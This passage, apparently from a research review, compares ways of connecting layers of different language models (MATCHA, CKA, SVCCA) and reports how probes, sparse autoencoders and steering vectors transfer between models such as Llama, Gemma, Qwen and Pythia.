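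They also conclude that the best correspondence may depend on the prompt, because versions with a fixed learned map did worse. Another of their comparisons weakens this conclusion. When they averaged MATCHA's weights over validation prompts and used the average for every test prompt, this fixed map had the highest precision for 21 of the 42 pairs, compared with 19 for the version that adapts to each prompt. The fixed map was less reliable, however. From Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma, its precision was 0.255, compared with 0.928 for the adaptive version. A fixed map can still work well for many pairs, which matters because CKA and the relative-depth rule both produce fixed maps.

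A stitched network could also use a blend of source layers, but it would have to run the source network up to the deepest layer in the blend. It would also need a map that works for every token, whereas MATCHA learns only from the last token.

### CKA within and between model families

An independent researcher tested whether models with higher CKA are easier to connect, and posted the results on an online forum. The study compared models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on 10,000 texts, using debiased CKA at nine depths in each model:

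| Models | Highest CKA | Average CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 0.914 | 0.605 |
| Gemma 2B and Qwen 1.5B | 0.222 | 0.112 |
| Llama 1B and Pythia 1.4B | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Llama 3B and Gemma 2B | 0.184 | 0.100 |
| Llama 3B and Pythia 2.8B | 0.181 | 0.052 |

The scores between families are low but higher than chance. The researcher shuffled the texts 500 times, and no shuffle produced a score as high as the original order did.

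The transfer tests covered only two of the five pairs, Llama 1B to Llama 3B and Gemma to Qwen. The researcher fitted a linear map on general text and used it to transfer probes. Within the Llama family, a transferred probe for sports news reached 97% accuracy, compared with 98.6% for a probe trained directly on the larger model. Between Gemma and Qwen, the sports news probe reached 71%, a probe for toxic text reached 64%, and one for sentiment was close to chance.

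Transfer was thus successful where CKA was high, but two model pairs are too few to show that CKA predicts transfer. The Llama models also share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, which could both raise CKA and improve transfer. It is also hard to explain why fitting the Gemma–Qwen map on the news task itself lowered accuracy to 50%, when it should have made the task easier.

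The two pairs of models also provide no evidence about how to choose between layers of the same two models. The highest CKA between the Llama models was at the first layer measured in each, probably because their token embeddings are similar. Choosing the pair of layers with the highest CKA would connect the models before they have processed much of the text. Probing the source model first could rule out this choice if the label isn't easy to read at that layer.

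MATCHA's results suggest that low CKA doesn't rule out a useful map. Sudakov and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of the same Gemma and Qwen models, and their fixed average map had a precision of 0.919 in the same direction. The two studies used different texts, tokens and maps, so the comparison is only rough.

Models from one family don't always have high CKA either. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared models from the Pythia family and found that their early layers were similar across sizes. However, the middle layers of Pythia-2.8B had low CKA with every other Pythia model of at least 1 billion parameters, even though performance in the family generally improves steadily with size. Within Pythia-6.9B, CKA was relatively high among all layers except the first three and the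 last, much like the block structure in large ResNets.

### Choosing layers within a family

Chen and colleagues connected a small and a large model from each of three families and used SVCCA to choose the large model's layer. SVCCA discards low-variance directions and then measures how strongly the remaining ones correlate, so it tests more directly than CKA whether a linear map could connect two layers.

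The table gives the number of blocks before each connection and the average next-token loss, where lower is better:

| Small and large model | Blocks before the connection | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3 of 6, 4 of 12 | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 6 of 12, 10 of 24 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
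| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 20 of 26, 33 of 42 | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The relative-depth rule would have chosen depths of 6, 12 and about 32 blocks in the large models, while SVCCA chose 4, 10 and 33. SVCCA agreed closely with the rule for Gemma and chose somewhat earlier layers for the other two models. Chen and colleagues leave a closer analysis of how the results depend on the layer to future work, so we can't tell whether departing from the rule helped.

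None of the stitched models did better than the small model alone. Training the maps on next-token prediction instead of reconstruction error might have given better results. The receiver's loss also depended on direction, rising by 0.92 when Gemma 2B fed Gemma 9B and by 0.21 in the opposite direction.

Brown and colleagues also found that direction mattered when they stitched together small models with different activation functions, GeLU and SoLU. GeLU is common in transformers, while SoLU aims to make individual units easier to interpret. Feeding a SoLU model into a GeLU model gave a higher loss than the reverse at every layer they tested. They stitched each model to itself to check whether stitching layers were simply harder to train when the receiver was a GeLU model. Training difficulty didn't fully explain the results, since both mixed connections did worse than a GeLU model stitched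 to itself. They suggest that SoLU layers hold less useful information.

### What transfers between the connected layers

An affine map can move a probe from the small model to the large one without any retraining. Let $h$ be the large model's activations, $hP+b$ the map down to the small model, and $w$ the small model's probe. Then

$$(hP+b)w = h(Pw) + bw$$

so the transferred probe is an ordinary linear probe on the large model, with weights $Pw$ and a new constant. Chen and colleagues tested this on eight classification datasets with the Pythia models. On average, a probe trained on the 70M model and applied to mapped activations of the 160M model was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model itself.

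The same algebra can transfer sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. The transferred versions worked less well. For Gemma, the share of variance left unexplained rose from 21% in the small model to 42% in the large one. One reason is that the features can span no more dimensions of the large model than the small model has units. The transferred autoencoder was still a useful starting point for training. With Pythia, training from it needed 30–50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance.

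In GPT-2, features that respond to the structure of a sentence, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features that respond to meaning tended to transfer either very well or poorly.

Steering vectors that control the response language also gave mixed results. A vector transferred from Gemma 2B made Gemma 9B answer in German 83% of the time, compared with 85% for a vector computed in Gemma 9B itself. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. Transfer tended to work better for languages that were more common in a sample of web text. The German and Greek vectors went through the same map between the same two layers, so a single similarity score for those layers could not have predicted both results.
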